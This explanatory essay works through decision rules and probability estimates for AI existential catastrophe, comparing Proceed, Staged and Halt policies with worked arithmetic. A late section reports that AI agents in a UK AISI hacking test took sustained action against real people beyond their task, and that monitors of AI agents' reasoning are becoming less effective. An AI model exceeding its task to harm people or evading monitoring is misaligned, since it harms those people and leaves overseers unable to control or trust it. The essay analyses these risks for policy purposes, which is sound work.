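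If "AI is benign" has a weight of 1 in the running example and "AI is dangerous" has a smaller weight, w, the largest weighted regret is 1000w for Proceed, 100 for Halt and 30 for Staged (provided w is no more than 0.6). Proceed has the lowest of these figures if w is below 0.03, and Staged has the lowest if w is above 0.03. In the expected-value calculation, the dividing line was a probability of 3.1 per cent. The weights do not mean the same thing as probabilities, but deciding whether the danger deserves a weight of 0.02 or 0.04 is almost the same problem as choosing between probabilities of 2 and 4 per cent.

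Defenders of RDM can concede that the method still needs judgements of likelihood, but claim an advantage because it needs them later and for a narrower question. The study found that Staged gets into trouble with dangerous AI when the tests miss more than about 2.6 per cent of dangerous systems, which is more useful to know than the number of failures. Finding this threshold doesn't require a probability of doom. People who disagree about that probability can then ask how good the tests are likely to be, which auditors can partly answer by experiment.

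This defence depends on having a model that connects the assumptions to the results. The water agency's model included rainfall, aquifers and imported supplies, and engineers understood reasonably well how these affected one another. In the running example, the connection between a missed system and a loss of 1000 is only an assumption. Nobody has a tested model of how a failed safeguard would lead to a loss of control, or of how governments would respond as it happened. Analysts could run several rival models and look for policies that did well in all of them, but a policy could pass thousands of simulations and still fail if events followed a route to catastrophe that every model had left out.

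## Whether ignorance should raise or lower the estimated risk

Whichever decision rule people use for AI, they end up judging how likely catastrophe is, or at least how seriously to take it. People who agree that they know very little still disagree about whether their ignorance should raise or lower the estimate. Some think it is a reason to treat catastrophe as a remote possibility, while others think it is a reason to rate the danger higher, because nobody can rule out the worst.

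Cowen thinks ignorance should lower the estimated risk. He recommends "radical agnosticism", on which every specific scenario is fairly unlikely. Extinction by AI is then one distant possibility among many, and he thinks people who argue themselves into worrying about it have fallen for "an illusion of predictability".

Any specific extinction scenario is unlikely, but that doesn't make extinction unlikely. The chance that a bridge player is dealt any particular hand of 13 cards is about one in 635 billion, yet the chance of getting at least one ace is about 70 per cent, because so many different hands contain one. Extinction is more like getting an ace, since many scenarios could lead to it. Each could be very unlikely even if their total probability were high. Any good future is also improbable if it is described in enough detail.

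### The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

Scott Alexander named this reasoning the "safe uncertainty fallacy" in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, an Astral Codex Ten reply to Cowen, whose blog is Marginal Revolution ("MR"). The fallacy is to conclude that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. Alexander could not see how the conclusion follows, so he tried three ways of filling the gap and tested them on an imaginary case in which astronomers see a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

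Perhaps Cowen means that things very rarely kill all of humanity, so the estimate should stay very low until strong evidence raises it. But nobody would dismiss the starship for that reason, since there is no record of what alien starships do. Without a direct record, one can look at similar cases, and for AI there are at least two sets of them. People have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture, and none has killed everyone. Alexander also counts about a dozen times when one species of early human gave rise to a more intelligent one, and each time the successor wiped out its predecessor. The inventions suggest a risk near zero, while the early humans suggest one near 100 per cent. Anyone who prefers one set has to argue that AI resembles it more closely, and Alexander complains that Cowen does not do so.

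Cowen might instead be counting scenarios. If the future could go in a hundred ways and only one of them is extinction, the chance would seem to be 1 per cent. But the number of scenarios is no guide to the danger, because they are not equally likely or even equally detailed. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries, travellers who want to buy uranium, or long dead, and someone could keep adding to this list until the chance that they kill everyone looked negligible.

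The remaining reading is that anything nobody can prove has a probability of zero. Alexander compares this with doctors who told the public to relax when the new coronavirus appeared because they had found no study showing that it spread between people, though they had none showing that it couldn't. Doubting a claim that has no evidence is often sensible. We doubt that a new drug cures cancer, for example, because most drugs don't, but nobody has a comparable record for machines more intelligent than people.

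Alexander's replies show that ignorance of the risk doesn't imply safety, but they don't establish how large the risk is. He says that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 per cent, and illustrates this with the meaningless question of whether "bloxors" are "greeblic". He does not apply this rule to AI. His own estimate, reached by thinking about the question at length, is a 33 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction.

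### Counting possibilities

Alexander's 50 per cent comes from the principle of insufficient reason, which treats the possibilities as equally likely. The rule works well for a die, because the faces are alike and everyone agrees that there are six, but it works badly when nobody knows how to divide up the possibilities. Suppose a bag holds a ball of unknown colour. If "it is red", "it is black" and "it is yellow" each get 50 per cent, the total is an impossible 150 per cent. To avoid this, one has to decide how many colours there are, which someone who knows nothing about the bag cannot do.

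The same trouble arises with AI. If the only possibilities are that AI causes an existential catastrophe and that it doesn't, each gets 50 per cent. But someone could list three: AI kills everyone, AI leaves people alive but permanently powerless, or neither happens. Two of these are existential catastrophes, so the probability of catastrophe rises to 67 per cent. Listing 99 kinds of good future and one catastrophe lowers it to 1 per cent, and doing the reverse raises it to 99 per cent. In the running example, a 1 per cent chance that AI is dangerous favours Proceed, 50 per cent favours Staged and 99 per cent favours Halt, so someone could get whichever option they wanted by choosing how to list the possibilities.

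The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what the principle implies when there are past cases to learn from. Someone who begins by treating every possible frequency as equally likely, and then sees an event happen k times in n trials, should give it a probability of

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

on the next trial. For a hundred inventions that killed nobody, this gives 1/102, or about 1 per cent. For a dozen early humans that all replaced their predecessors, it gives 13/14, or about 93 per cent. Both are less extreme than the raw records, because a limited run of cases cannot establish that something never happens or always does. But the formula gives no help in choosing between the records, and that choice makes a difference of 92 percentage points.

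### Doubting one's own argument

Ignorance has a more definite effect on an estimate through the chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked this out for very small risks, such as the chance that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. When experts calculate that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance, their figure is the probability on the assumption that their argument is sound. Someone deciding whether to switch on the collider needs the overall probability:

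P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed).

Here X is the catastrophe, P(X | sound) is its probability if the argument is sound, and P(X | flawed) is its probability if the argument is flawed. If the chance of a flaw is only one in a thousand, and P(X | flawed) is also one in a thousand, the second term alone is one in a million, a thousand times the experts' figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the most likely explanation would be that the experts had made a mistake.

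The chance that an argument is flawed is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them got the scrutiny that leading journals get. Most retractions are due to honest errors, and many errors never lead to a retraction. An argument can go wrong in its background theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in the calculation. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. If the theory has a 95 per cent chance of being adequate, the model has a 90 per cent chance of being adequate given an adequate theory, and the calculation has a 98 per cent chance of being correct, the chance that the whole argument is sound is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98, or about 84 per cent.

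Now take someone with an argument that the chance of AI catastrophe is one in a million. She thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the argument is flawed, in which case she would put the risk at 10 per cent. Her overall estimate should be

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001,

or about 0.1 per cent. Doubt has raised it a thousandfold.

Doubt lowers a very high estimate in the same way. Suppose someone else has an argument that catastrophe is 90 per cent likely. He gives it a 30 per cent chance of being flawed, and would put the risk at 5 per cent if it were. His overall estimate should be

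0.90 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.645,

or 64.5 per cent. Ord and colleagues point out this symmetry themselves. They write mostly about estimates that doubt raises because they are interested in catastrophes that experts have called very unlikely.

A very low estimate has far more room to rise than to fall. titotal describes a curve that researchers fitted to the death tolls of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks. Extending it to the entire human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists cause extinction within 50 years. titotal advises against taking this figure seriously, since the curve would have to hold far beyond any attack on record, and a slight downward bend could make the true figure a thousand times smaller. If the figure is equally likely to be right or a thousand times too high, the average of the two possibilities is about half the original. If it is equally likely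 to be right or a thousand times too low, the average is about 500 times the original.

Whether these corrections change the decision depends on their size. In the running example, Proceed stops being the best option when the estimated risk reaches about 3.1 per cent. The woman whose argument gave one in a million would switch to Staged only if she thought the argument had about a 31 per cent chance of being flawed. The man whose argument gave 90 per cent would switch from Halt to Staged if he raised the chance of a flaw to about 37 per cent. A small allowance for error would change neither choice, but 31 or 37 per cent is not outlandish in a subject with no settled theory and no past cases.

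The formula also needs an estimate of the risk if the argument is flawed, and ignorance does not supply one. The result always lies between the two risks, so doubt moves an estimate towards whatever the person would believe without the argument. If the man thought the risk would be 95 per cent if his argument failed, doubt would raise his estimate.

Choosing this fallback carelessly can do a lot of damage. titotal imagines a friend, Ed, who is asked how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. Ed knows little about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99 per cent sure of anything, so he says 5 per cent. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, which makes Ed's answer roughly 700 times too high. He has mistaken his ignorance of volcanoes for a fact about how often they erupt. Everyone can reasonably expect many events not to happen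 even though nobody knows their exact probability. One example is a particular head of state dying next year by slipping on a banana peel.

Better arguments reduce the need for a fallback. If two independent arguments each have a 10 per cent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 1 per cent. Independence is hard to achieve for AI, because people who give several reasons for optimism or alarm often base them all on the same assumption, for example about how quickly AI systems will improve.

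### Chains of safeguards

A different approach is to divide survival into safeguards and estimate the chance that each one fails. Safety engineers picture safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, in which an accident happens only if the holes in every slice line up. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), apply the picture to AI with four slices:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop anyone from building extremely powerful AI.
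- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any AI system that has destructive goals.

Catastrophe requires all four safeguards to fail at some point in the next few thousand years. If they are independent and each fails half the time, the probability of catastrophe is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues estimate the chance that each safeguard works if the ones before it have failed, so they don't assume independence. They also show how the probability of catastrophe varies with these estimates.

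| View | Technical plateau works | Cultural plateau works | Alignment works | Oversight works | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

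The pessimist thinks each safeguard is nine times as likely to fail as the strong optimist does, which makes the pessimist's probability of catastrophe 6,561 times as high. Cappelen and colleagues also consider a hesitant pessimist who gives each safeguard a 5 to 25 per cent chance of working. They put the resulting probability of catastrophe at roughly 24 to 81 per cent, but the lower end should be 0.75⁴, or about 32 per cent.

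They think the strong optimist is unreasonable, because each safeguard faces a serious obstacle. AI keeps improving, companies and countries are racing one another, the goals of powerful AI may conflict with human ones, and oversight would have to work almost perfectly for a very long time. They argue that the risk is at least 5 per cent. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80 per cent chance of working leaves a 20 per cent chance that extremely powerful AI arrives. To keep the total risk below 5 per cent, she must then be more than 75 per cent confident that alignment or oversight will work. That is a strong commitment, although someone with good reasons to trust engineers might accept it.

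Multiplying four even chances to get 6.25 per cent assumes that the safeguards fail independently. Suppose instead that the first safeguard fails half the time, but whatever defeats it also tends to defeat the others, so each later one fails 80 per cent of the time once its predecessors have failed. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.5 × 0.8³, or about 26 per cent. If all four always fail together, it is 50 per cent.

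In a commentary on the model, Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that even complete indifference implies more than 6.25 per cent. People would probably use AI to oversee powerful AI, and that would work only if the AI doing the overseeing was itself aligned. Grossi therefore divides oversight into methods that rely on aligned AI and methods that do not, and gives each half of the 50 per cent. If alignment has failed, only the second kind can work, which leaves oversight a 25 per cent chance. The result is

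0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.375%.

Grossi calls this an increase of roughly 33 per cent, but it is 50 per cent. He then raises the figure to about 10.4 per cent by dividing oversight into three kinds, one of which depends on a successful ban.

The point about linked failures is sound, but indifference doesn't require these numbers. Cappelen and colleagues gave oversight a 50 per cent chance of working after alignment had failed. Grossi gives oversight a 50 per cent chance in general, then works out how much of it remains after alignment fails. Someone who knows nothing has no more reason to start from one assumption than the other. Grossi's assumptions also conflict. He supposes that aligned AI would always make oversight work, and that alignment has a 50 per cent chance of success. Oversight methods that rely on aligned AI should therefore account for oversight's entire 50 per cent, leaving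 none for other methods. Oversight would then be certain to fail whenever alignment did, and the probability of catastrophe would be 12.5 per cent.

Grossi shows that the figure can just as easily fall. The four safeguards may not be the only ones, so he adds a fifth for "other survival stories" and gives it an even chance too. That halves the original 6.25 per cent to about 3.1. If the fifth turned out to cover four separate stories, each with an even chance, the probability would be 0.5⁸, or 0.39 per cent. He concludes that since nobody knows how many stories are missing, it may be impossible to estimate the probability of catastrophe, even as a range, without some assumption about the missing ones.

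The philosopher Leonard Dung draws a more hopeful lesson in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*. Leaving items out of a list of ways to survive leads to an overestimate of the risk, while leaving them out of a list of ways to be destroyed, such as Carlsmith's, leads to an underestimate. The two methods therefore give an upper and a lower limit. If the lower limit comes out above the upper one, at least one estimate must be wrong. Dung's example of a neglected survival story is a world with many superhuman AI systems, none of them aligned, in which the others would resist any system that tried to take control.

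In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper limit on the risk, but they doubt that the limit is much too high. They compare the method to listing the reasons a friend might miss a party, such as illness or a babysitter who cancels. The friend could stay away for a reason nobody had thought of, but that would be surprising. The comparison is less reassuring than they suggest, because people know the usual list is nearly complete from having seen many guests miss parties, and nobody has seen a civilisation survive superhuman AI. The limit also holds only if the estimates for the listed survival stories are right, and someone who is too confident in oversight will set it too low.

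The most arbitrary choice is whether to assume that one working safeguard is enough for humanity to survive or that several things must all go right. If any one of four safeguards would be enough, and each has an even chance of working, the probability of catastrophe is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 per cent. If survival instead requires four things to go right, each with an even chance, the probability is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 93.75 per cent. Giving each part an even chance does not determine which assumption is correct.

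### Means and medians

Uncertainty about each link can also change the result, even if everyone agrees on what the links are. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates's entry in a forecasting competition, argues that such uncertainty makes a low risk more likely than people realise. Bates asked 42 people with an interest in AI risk to estimate the probability of each of six steps, adapted from Carlsmith's, that would lead from the invention of general AI to a catastrophe caused by AI out of human control. Their typical answers ranged from 57 per cent, for the chance that the AI would go on to disempower nearly everyone, to 97 per cent, for the chance of strong incentives to build and use general AI. Multiplying all six typical answers gave 18.7 per cent.

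Bates then ran a simulation 5,000 times. Each run picked one person's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the six answers together. About half the results were below 3 per cent, and about one in 20 was 50 per cent or more. The geometric mean, calculated by multiplying all the results together and taking the 5,000th root, was about 1.6 per cent.

The results bunch at the low end because a high answer cannot make up for a low one. Six answers of 60 per cent multiply to 4.7 per cent. If one of them is 10 per cent instead, the product falls to 0.8 per cent, and raising another to 100 per cent, the maximum, brings it back to only 1.3 per cent. A high result therefore requires pessimistic answers at every step.

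The arithmetic is correct, but 1.6 per cent is the wrong number for most decisions. Suppose a traveller has to board one of three planes, chosen by lot, whose chances of crashing are 0.1, 2 and 40 per cent. The median and the geometric mean are both 2 per cent. But her chance of dying is the ordinary mean, about 14 per cent, because she has a one-in-three chance of boarding the most dangerous plane. Dominitz and Manski make the same point about a doctor who is unsure how likely a patient is to be ill. A doctor who maximises expected welfare should act as if the true probability were the mean of the possible probabilities, since each extra percentage point of risk adds the same amount of expected harm.

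When Bates multiplied the ordinary means of his respondents' answers, he got 9.7 per cent. This is also roughly the mean of the simulation's results, because the simulation draws each step separately. In the running example, someone who put the chance that AI is dangerous at 1.6 per cent would choose Proceed, while someone who put it at 9.7 per cent would choose Staged. The choice therefore depends on how one averages the same 42 people's answers, and a person who wants to maximise expected value needs the mean.

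Bates's main claim is about the whole spread of results, and he warns against relying on any single figure. He says we probably live in a low-risk world, and recommends more research to find out whether we do. This treats disagreement between people as if it were a count of possible worlds. But a respondent who says 50 per cent might believe the outcome depends on chance. Another might think controlling AI will turn out to be either easy or nearly impossible, and not know which. They give the same answer, but only the second thinks there is a low-risk world and a high-risk one to tell apart.

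The number of steps also affects the result. A 50 per cent chance at each of the six steps would give 0.5⁶, or about 1.6 per cent, without a survey or a simulation. Bates's mechanism also works only if every step is necessary. If several separate routes lead to catastrophe, as Wood argued against More, each route adds to the total probability. Bates does not think his figure makes the danger negligible. He would think very hard before donating bone marrow to a stranger if a doctor told him it carried a 1.6 per cent chance of death.

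### Which way the estimates lean

Most published figures come from personal judgement, so it also matters whether the people who give them tend to err in one direction. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the figures are too high. Many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and people who believe that can easily conclude that it might do terrible harm. Among people who work on AI safety, a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment. Forecasting also attracts people who worry about existential risk. Now that the 2022 tournament's medians are public, later forecasters may start from them and make only small changes, so their estimates could converge without new evidence.

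Narayanan and Kapoor also blame scoring rules for inflating risk estimates. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, while one who overestimates the probability of a rare event is penalized very little. They argue that a forecaster considering a wide range of probabilities therefore does best to report the higher end.

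That overstates the effect. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that the true probability is 0.1 per cent and that it is 9.9 per cent. Her mean is 5 per cent. If she reports q, her expected logarithmic score is

0.05 × ln q + 0.95 × ln(1 − q),

which is highest when q is 0.05. The rule rewards her for reporting the mean. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this in a note, but add that the median may be closer to what people intuitively mean by a "true belief". Even so, the traveller choosing a plane needs the mean, so a rule that elicits it does not inflate the estimate for anyone who wants to use it in an expected-value calculation. Nor could this penalty have directly affected the tournament's figures for extinction by 2100, which the organisers scored by how well participants predicted one another's answers.

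Cowen argues that estimates run high because it is easier to describe how everything might end than how a complicated world would hold together, so people become gloomier the longer they speculate. titotal notes that films about killer robots may add to this, because people overestimate the chance of things they can easily picture. One remedy is to describe survival in the same detail. Cappelen and colleagues did this and found that stories of survival can be just as speculative as stories of doom.

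There are also reasons to think estimates are too low. People tend to expect the future to resemble the present, which is one reason they ignore warnings of natural disasters. They may avoid information that would make them feel doomed, and experts may lower their public estimates for fear of sounding alarmist. Both groups in the 2022 tournament underestimated how fast AI would improve. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that there are reasons for underestimation but find them less persuasive. They set these reasons aside because they think people who want to restrict AI must justify their figures first. Even if that rule is right, it is not evidence that the figures are too high.

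Nobody has measured how large any of these biases is for AI, so their net effect is unknown, and counting the biases on each side is no better than counting scenarios. A modest correction could still matter for the AI experts' median in the tournament, because it lies almost on the threshold between Proceed and Staged. Halving the median to correct for selection bias would clearly favour Proceed, while doubling it because the experts had underestimated AI progress would clearly favour Staged.

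### Outcomes nobody has listed

All these methods start from outcomes that somebody has thought of. In a 2013 passage that Dominitz and Manski quote, the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin considered outcomes that nobody has foreseen. They imagined a regulator choosing between an option whose consequences are well understood and one whose consequences depend heavily on surprises. If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis that covers only the known risks will underestimate the harm from the less familiar option, which gives the regulator a reason for precaution. This argument fails if surprises are as likely to be pleasant as unpleasant, because leaving them out then favours neither option.

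Dominitz and Manski put this into a formula in November 2026. They add a single unlisted state of the world to the listed ones and give it a degree of membership, which is like the weights they give the listed states. Because nobody can know how well each option would do in a state nobody can describe, they ask only for limits on how much better or worse one option might do there than the other.

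Their method is easy to apply to Proceed and Staged. Suppose someone gives "AI is benign" a weight of 0.99 and "AI is dangerous" a weight of 0.01. Proceed is better by 30 in the first state and worse by 950 in the second, so its weighted advantage is

0.99 × 30 − 0.01 × 950 = 20.2.

She now adds an unlisted state with a weight of 0.05, which is allowed because the weights need not add up to 1. The effect on the comparison depends on what she assumes about surprises.

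| How much better Staged would do than Proceed in the unlisted state | Shift towards Staged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Between −300 and 300 | −15 to 15 | Proceed stays ahead |
| Between 100 and 1000 | 5 to 50 | No definite ranking |
| Between 500 and 1000 | 25 to 50 | Staged is better |

Surprises must therefore be unpleasant enough, and carry enough weight, to outweigh the 20.2. Minimax regret requires less, because it counts only the worst surprise. With limits of 100 and 1000, the largest weighted regret is 0.05 × 1000, or 50, for Proceed and 0.99 × 30, or 29.7, for Staged, so the rule picks Staged. If a surprise could favour either option by as much as 1000, both would have a largest regret of 50 and the rule could not choose between them.

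History does not clearly show that surprises from new technology are mostly unpleasant. Grossi recalls that engineers first developed the steam engine mainly to pump water out of mines, and that Bell Laboratories at first declined to patent the laser because it saw no use for it in telephones. Both turned out to be far more useful than anyone expected. But people could keep the good uses of steam engines and lasers and abandon many of the bad ones, which they could not do if AI escaped their control. In that case, Cowen's remark that it is easier to destroy than to create would be a reason to worry, because human life depends on many conditions and most unplanned changes to them would be for the worse. Whether unlisted outcomes should raise the estimated danger therefore depends largely on whether people would keep control, which optimists and pessimists already disagree about.

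Ignorance does give people at both extremes a reason to moderate their estimates. Suppose one person starts at 0.12 per cent, like the sceptical group of forecasters, and another at 95 per cent. Each admits a 20 per cent chance that their reasoning is flawed, in which case they would put the risk at 5 per cent. Their estimates become 1.1 and 77 per cent. The higher estimate falls from about 790 times the lower one to about 70 times, but in the running example the first person would still choose Proceed and the second Halt. They would also have to defend the 5 per cent with evidence about AI, because it does not follow from ignorance.

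## Whether any option is safe, and what waiting would teach

In the running example, someone who puts the chance that AI is dangerous at 77 per cent chooses Halt partly because halting never does harm. Cowen denies that such an option exists, because we can't keep the world as it is. If he is right, at least one of the zeros in the bottom row is wrong.

The table below adds two states of the world. In the first, halting leads to disaster because a less careful rival builds the system or because AI would have averted some other catastrophe. In the second, the tests miss the danger, so Staged ends as badly as Proceed.

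| Option | AI is benign | AI is dangerous, tests work | Halting brings disaster | AI is dangerous, tests miss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −1000 | 100 | −1000 |
| Staged | 70 | −50 | 60 | −1000 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | −1000 | 0 |

With only the original two states, the maximin choice is Halt. If halting can bring disaster, Halt's worst outcome is −1000, the same as Proceed's, and the maximin choice becomes Staged. If the tests can also fail, every option can end at −1000, so all three tie. The advice can therefore change just because someone thinks of another way for things to go wrong, even if nobody has discovered anything about AI.

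Minimax regret rules out Halt but leaves Proceed and Staged tied, because with all four states the largest regret is 1,100 for Halt and 1,000 for each of the others. A maximin chooser could break her tie in favour of Halt by comparing second-worst outcomes, which are −1,000 for Proceed, −50 for Staged and 0 for Halt. But if she gives the rival and the other catastrophe separate columns, Halt has two outcomes of −1,000 and the comparison favours Staged.

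The new states also matter to someone who uses probabilities. Staged is better than Halt by 1,060 if halting brings disaster, and worse by 1,000 if the tests miss the danger, so the choice between them depends mainly on which of these is more likely. A difference of 7 percentage points between the two probabilities is enough to decide it, whatever the chance that AI is benign. The choice between Proceed and Staged changes much less, because they differ by only 40 in one of the new states and not at all in the other.

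### Would a rival build it anyway?

A rival can make halting disastrous only if it is willing and able to finish the system alone, and if the system would be dangerous in the rival's hands but safe in the hands of the country considering a halt. If the system would kill everyone no matter who built it, halting is no worse than proceeding.

Let a be the chance of catastrophe if the more careful country builds the system, b the chance if the rival builds it, and q the chance that a halt leads the rival to build it. Halting makes survival more likely when q × b is less than a, which means when

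q < a/b.

Mowshowitz's invented figures for America and China were 50 and 75 per cent, which puts the threshold at two thirds. On those figures, a halt would still reduce the risk unless the rival was more than 67 per cent likely to finish. If the rival were ten times as dangerous, the threshold would be 10 per cent. (This counts only survival and ignores the benefits of AI.)

There is good evidence that other developers would carry on if one company or country halted. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he estimates that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six to 12 months. Amodei runs one of those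 companies, so he has an interest in whether a pause is judged feasible. But Google did release four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, after Amodei had called for a slowdown and the head of Google DeepMind had backed the call.

It is less clear that a rival would soon reach a dangerous system by itself. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that America's lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially if China had to advance the frontier instead of following it. Followers can save time by training a model on a stronger one's answers, which is called distillation, or by stealing a finished model. To the extent that they rely on these methods, a halt by the leaders slows them too.

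Amodei's proposals also weaken his objection to a pause. According to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), he wants America to combine domestic regulation with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, blocks on China's remote use of data centres, and measures against theft and distillation. If these measures would slow China enough to make regulation safe, they would also make a temporary halt safer.

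When one AI company shows restraint, others sometimes follow. After Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised the same (Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*). But letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping development, and Mowshowitz complains that the companies have not delivered the full access they promised. The American and Chinese leaders rejected a slowdown, but Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

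Countries have enforced some bans on technology and secretly broken others. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972 and then secretly ran a vast programme to make them. By contrast, a Chinese court imprisoned the scientist He Jiankui in 2019 for creating the first gene-edited babies, work that many other countries also forbade. AI is more like biological weapons, because a government that thinks AI will decide wars has a strong motive to cheat.

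Most of this evidence concerns a halt by one side. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. Someone who answers yes should be working on a treaty and ways to verify it, while someone who answers no needs an argument against halting that still applies when rivals have paused too.

### Other catastrophes, and tests that fail

Halting could also be disastrous if AI would have prevented some other catastrophe. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in 10,000 from all natural causes and one in 30 from engineered pandemics. If the pandemic risk is spread evenly over the century, it is about 0.33 per cent over a ten-year halt. If better AI would have removed half of that risk, halting leaves it about 0.17 percentage points higher than it would have been.

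That is small next to the AI experts' 3 per cent, but not next to the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent. Ord's figures are also personal judgements. The calculation may also overstate the harm of halting, because people could keep using existing AI for medicine, and more advanced AI might help someone make the pathogen.

More direct evidence that testing can fail came in August 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the agents had been given internet access to give them the tools a real attacker has. People can learn more about a system from a more realistic test, but such a test also gives the system more opportunity to do harm.

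Developers also rely on monitors, often other AI systems, which review what an agent does and the reasoning it writes down. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warns that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected. The paper doesn't estimate how often a dangerous system would pass every test. Still, anyone who had assumed the tests would work should now give more weight to the column in which they fail.

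### The value of keeping options open

If every option might end in disaster, it matters which ones people could still abandon after learning more. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this in 1974 with the example of developing wild land. A government that preserves the land can still develop it later, but one that develops it cannot get the wilderness back. If the government expects to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, preserving it for now has an extra value, called option value, because the government can use what it learns. The government doesn't have to dislike risk for this value to exist.

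In a two-period version of the running example, suppose the chance that AI is dangerous is 5 per cent. A government can choose Proceed now, or wait one period and then decide. Waiting reduces the benefit of benign AI from 100 to 80.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Proceed now | 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1000 = 45 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then proceed | 0.95 × 80 − 0.05 × 1000 = 26 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then proceed only if AI is benign | 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 0 = 76 |

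Waiting is a mistake if it teaches nothing and a very good choice if it reveals the truth. Usually it will do something in between. If AI is dangerous, let q now be the chance that the wait reveals it, and suppose there are no false alarms. Waiting is then worth

26 + 50q,

which is more than 45 if q is above 38 per cent. The comparison with Staged is harder to win. Staged is worth 64 at this level of risk, so waiting beats it only if q is above 76 per cent.

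The lower the risk, the less there is to gain from waiting. If the chance of danger is below about 2 per cent, proceeding at once is better than waiting, even if waiting would certainly reveal whether the danger is real.

Sunstein drew a principle for regulators from Arrow and Fisher's argument. He thinks society should pay a premium to keep its options open when a harm may be irreversible and people can expect to learn more about it. Loss of control over AI would be such a harm. Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's alignment work and joined its board in September 2026, expects that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, they will "permanently lose control of it" (Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*). The size of the premium depends on how likely the harm is and how much people would learn, so regulators still have to judge both.

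### When to delay the rules instead

The same reasoning can favour delaying regulation, because regulation is partly irreversible too. A company cannot recover money spent complying with a useless rule, and a country that loses its lead may not regain it.

Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that AI tutors harm children's education, and a rule that prevents the harm has an unrecoverable cost of 30. If the government waits a year, it will find out whether the tutors are harmful, and it will need the rule only if they are. Suppose harmful tutors would do 10 of damage in that year. Regulating now costs 30 for certain, while waiting has an expected cost of 0.3 × (10 + 30) = 12, so the government should wait. Waiting is cheaper as long as the first year's damage would be less than 70. If the damage would be 1,000, waiting has an expected cost of 309, so the government should regulate at once.

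Option value therefore favours postponing whichever step would be harder to undo. For most everyday uses of AI, that may well be introducing regulation, but for a system that people might be unable to shut down, it is introducing the technology. Some steps can also be harder to undo than others within a single product. A company that runs a model on its own computers can usually switch it off, but once it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone can keep a copy. A government could reasonably let the company sell access to the model for a year before deciding whether to let it publish the weights.

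A halt keeps options open only if people can lift it. Someone who expects a temporary ban to become permanent because the officials who run it would never admit that AI was safe should count it as partly irreversible. But a country can repeal a bad law more easily than it can regain control of AI, so the risk of a permanent ban is more a reason to give the ban an expiry date or a review than to go ahead with AI.

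### Learning by waiting and learning by using

The example assumed that a government learns about AI while it waits. Economists who model the adoption of AI reach opposite conclusions depending on how they assume people learn.

In a 2023 model by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, society doesn't know whether a new technology can cause a disaster, and grows more confident that it can't the longer none happens. If disaster strikes, some industries that have adopted the technology may be unable to go back to the old one. The best policy in the model is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, society should adopt it more slowly when it improves faster.

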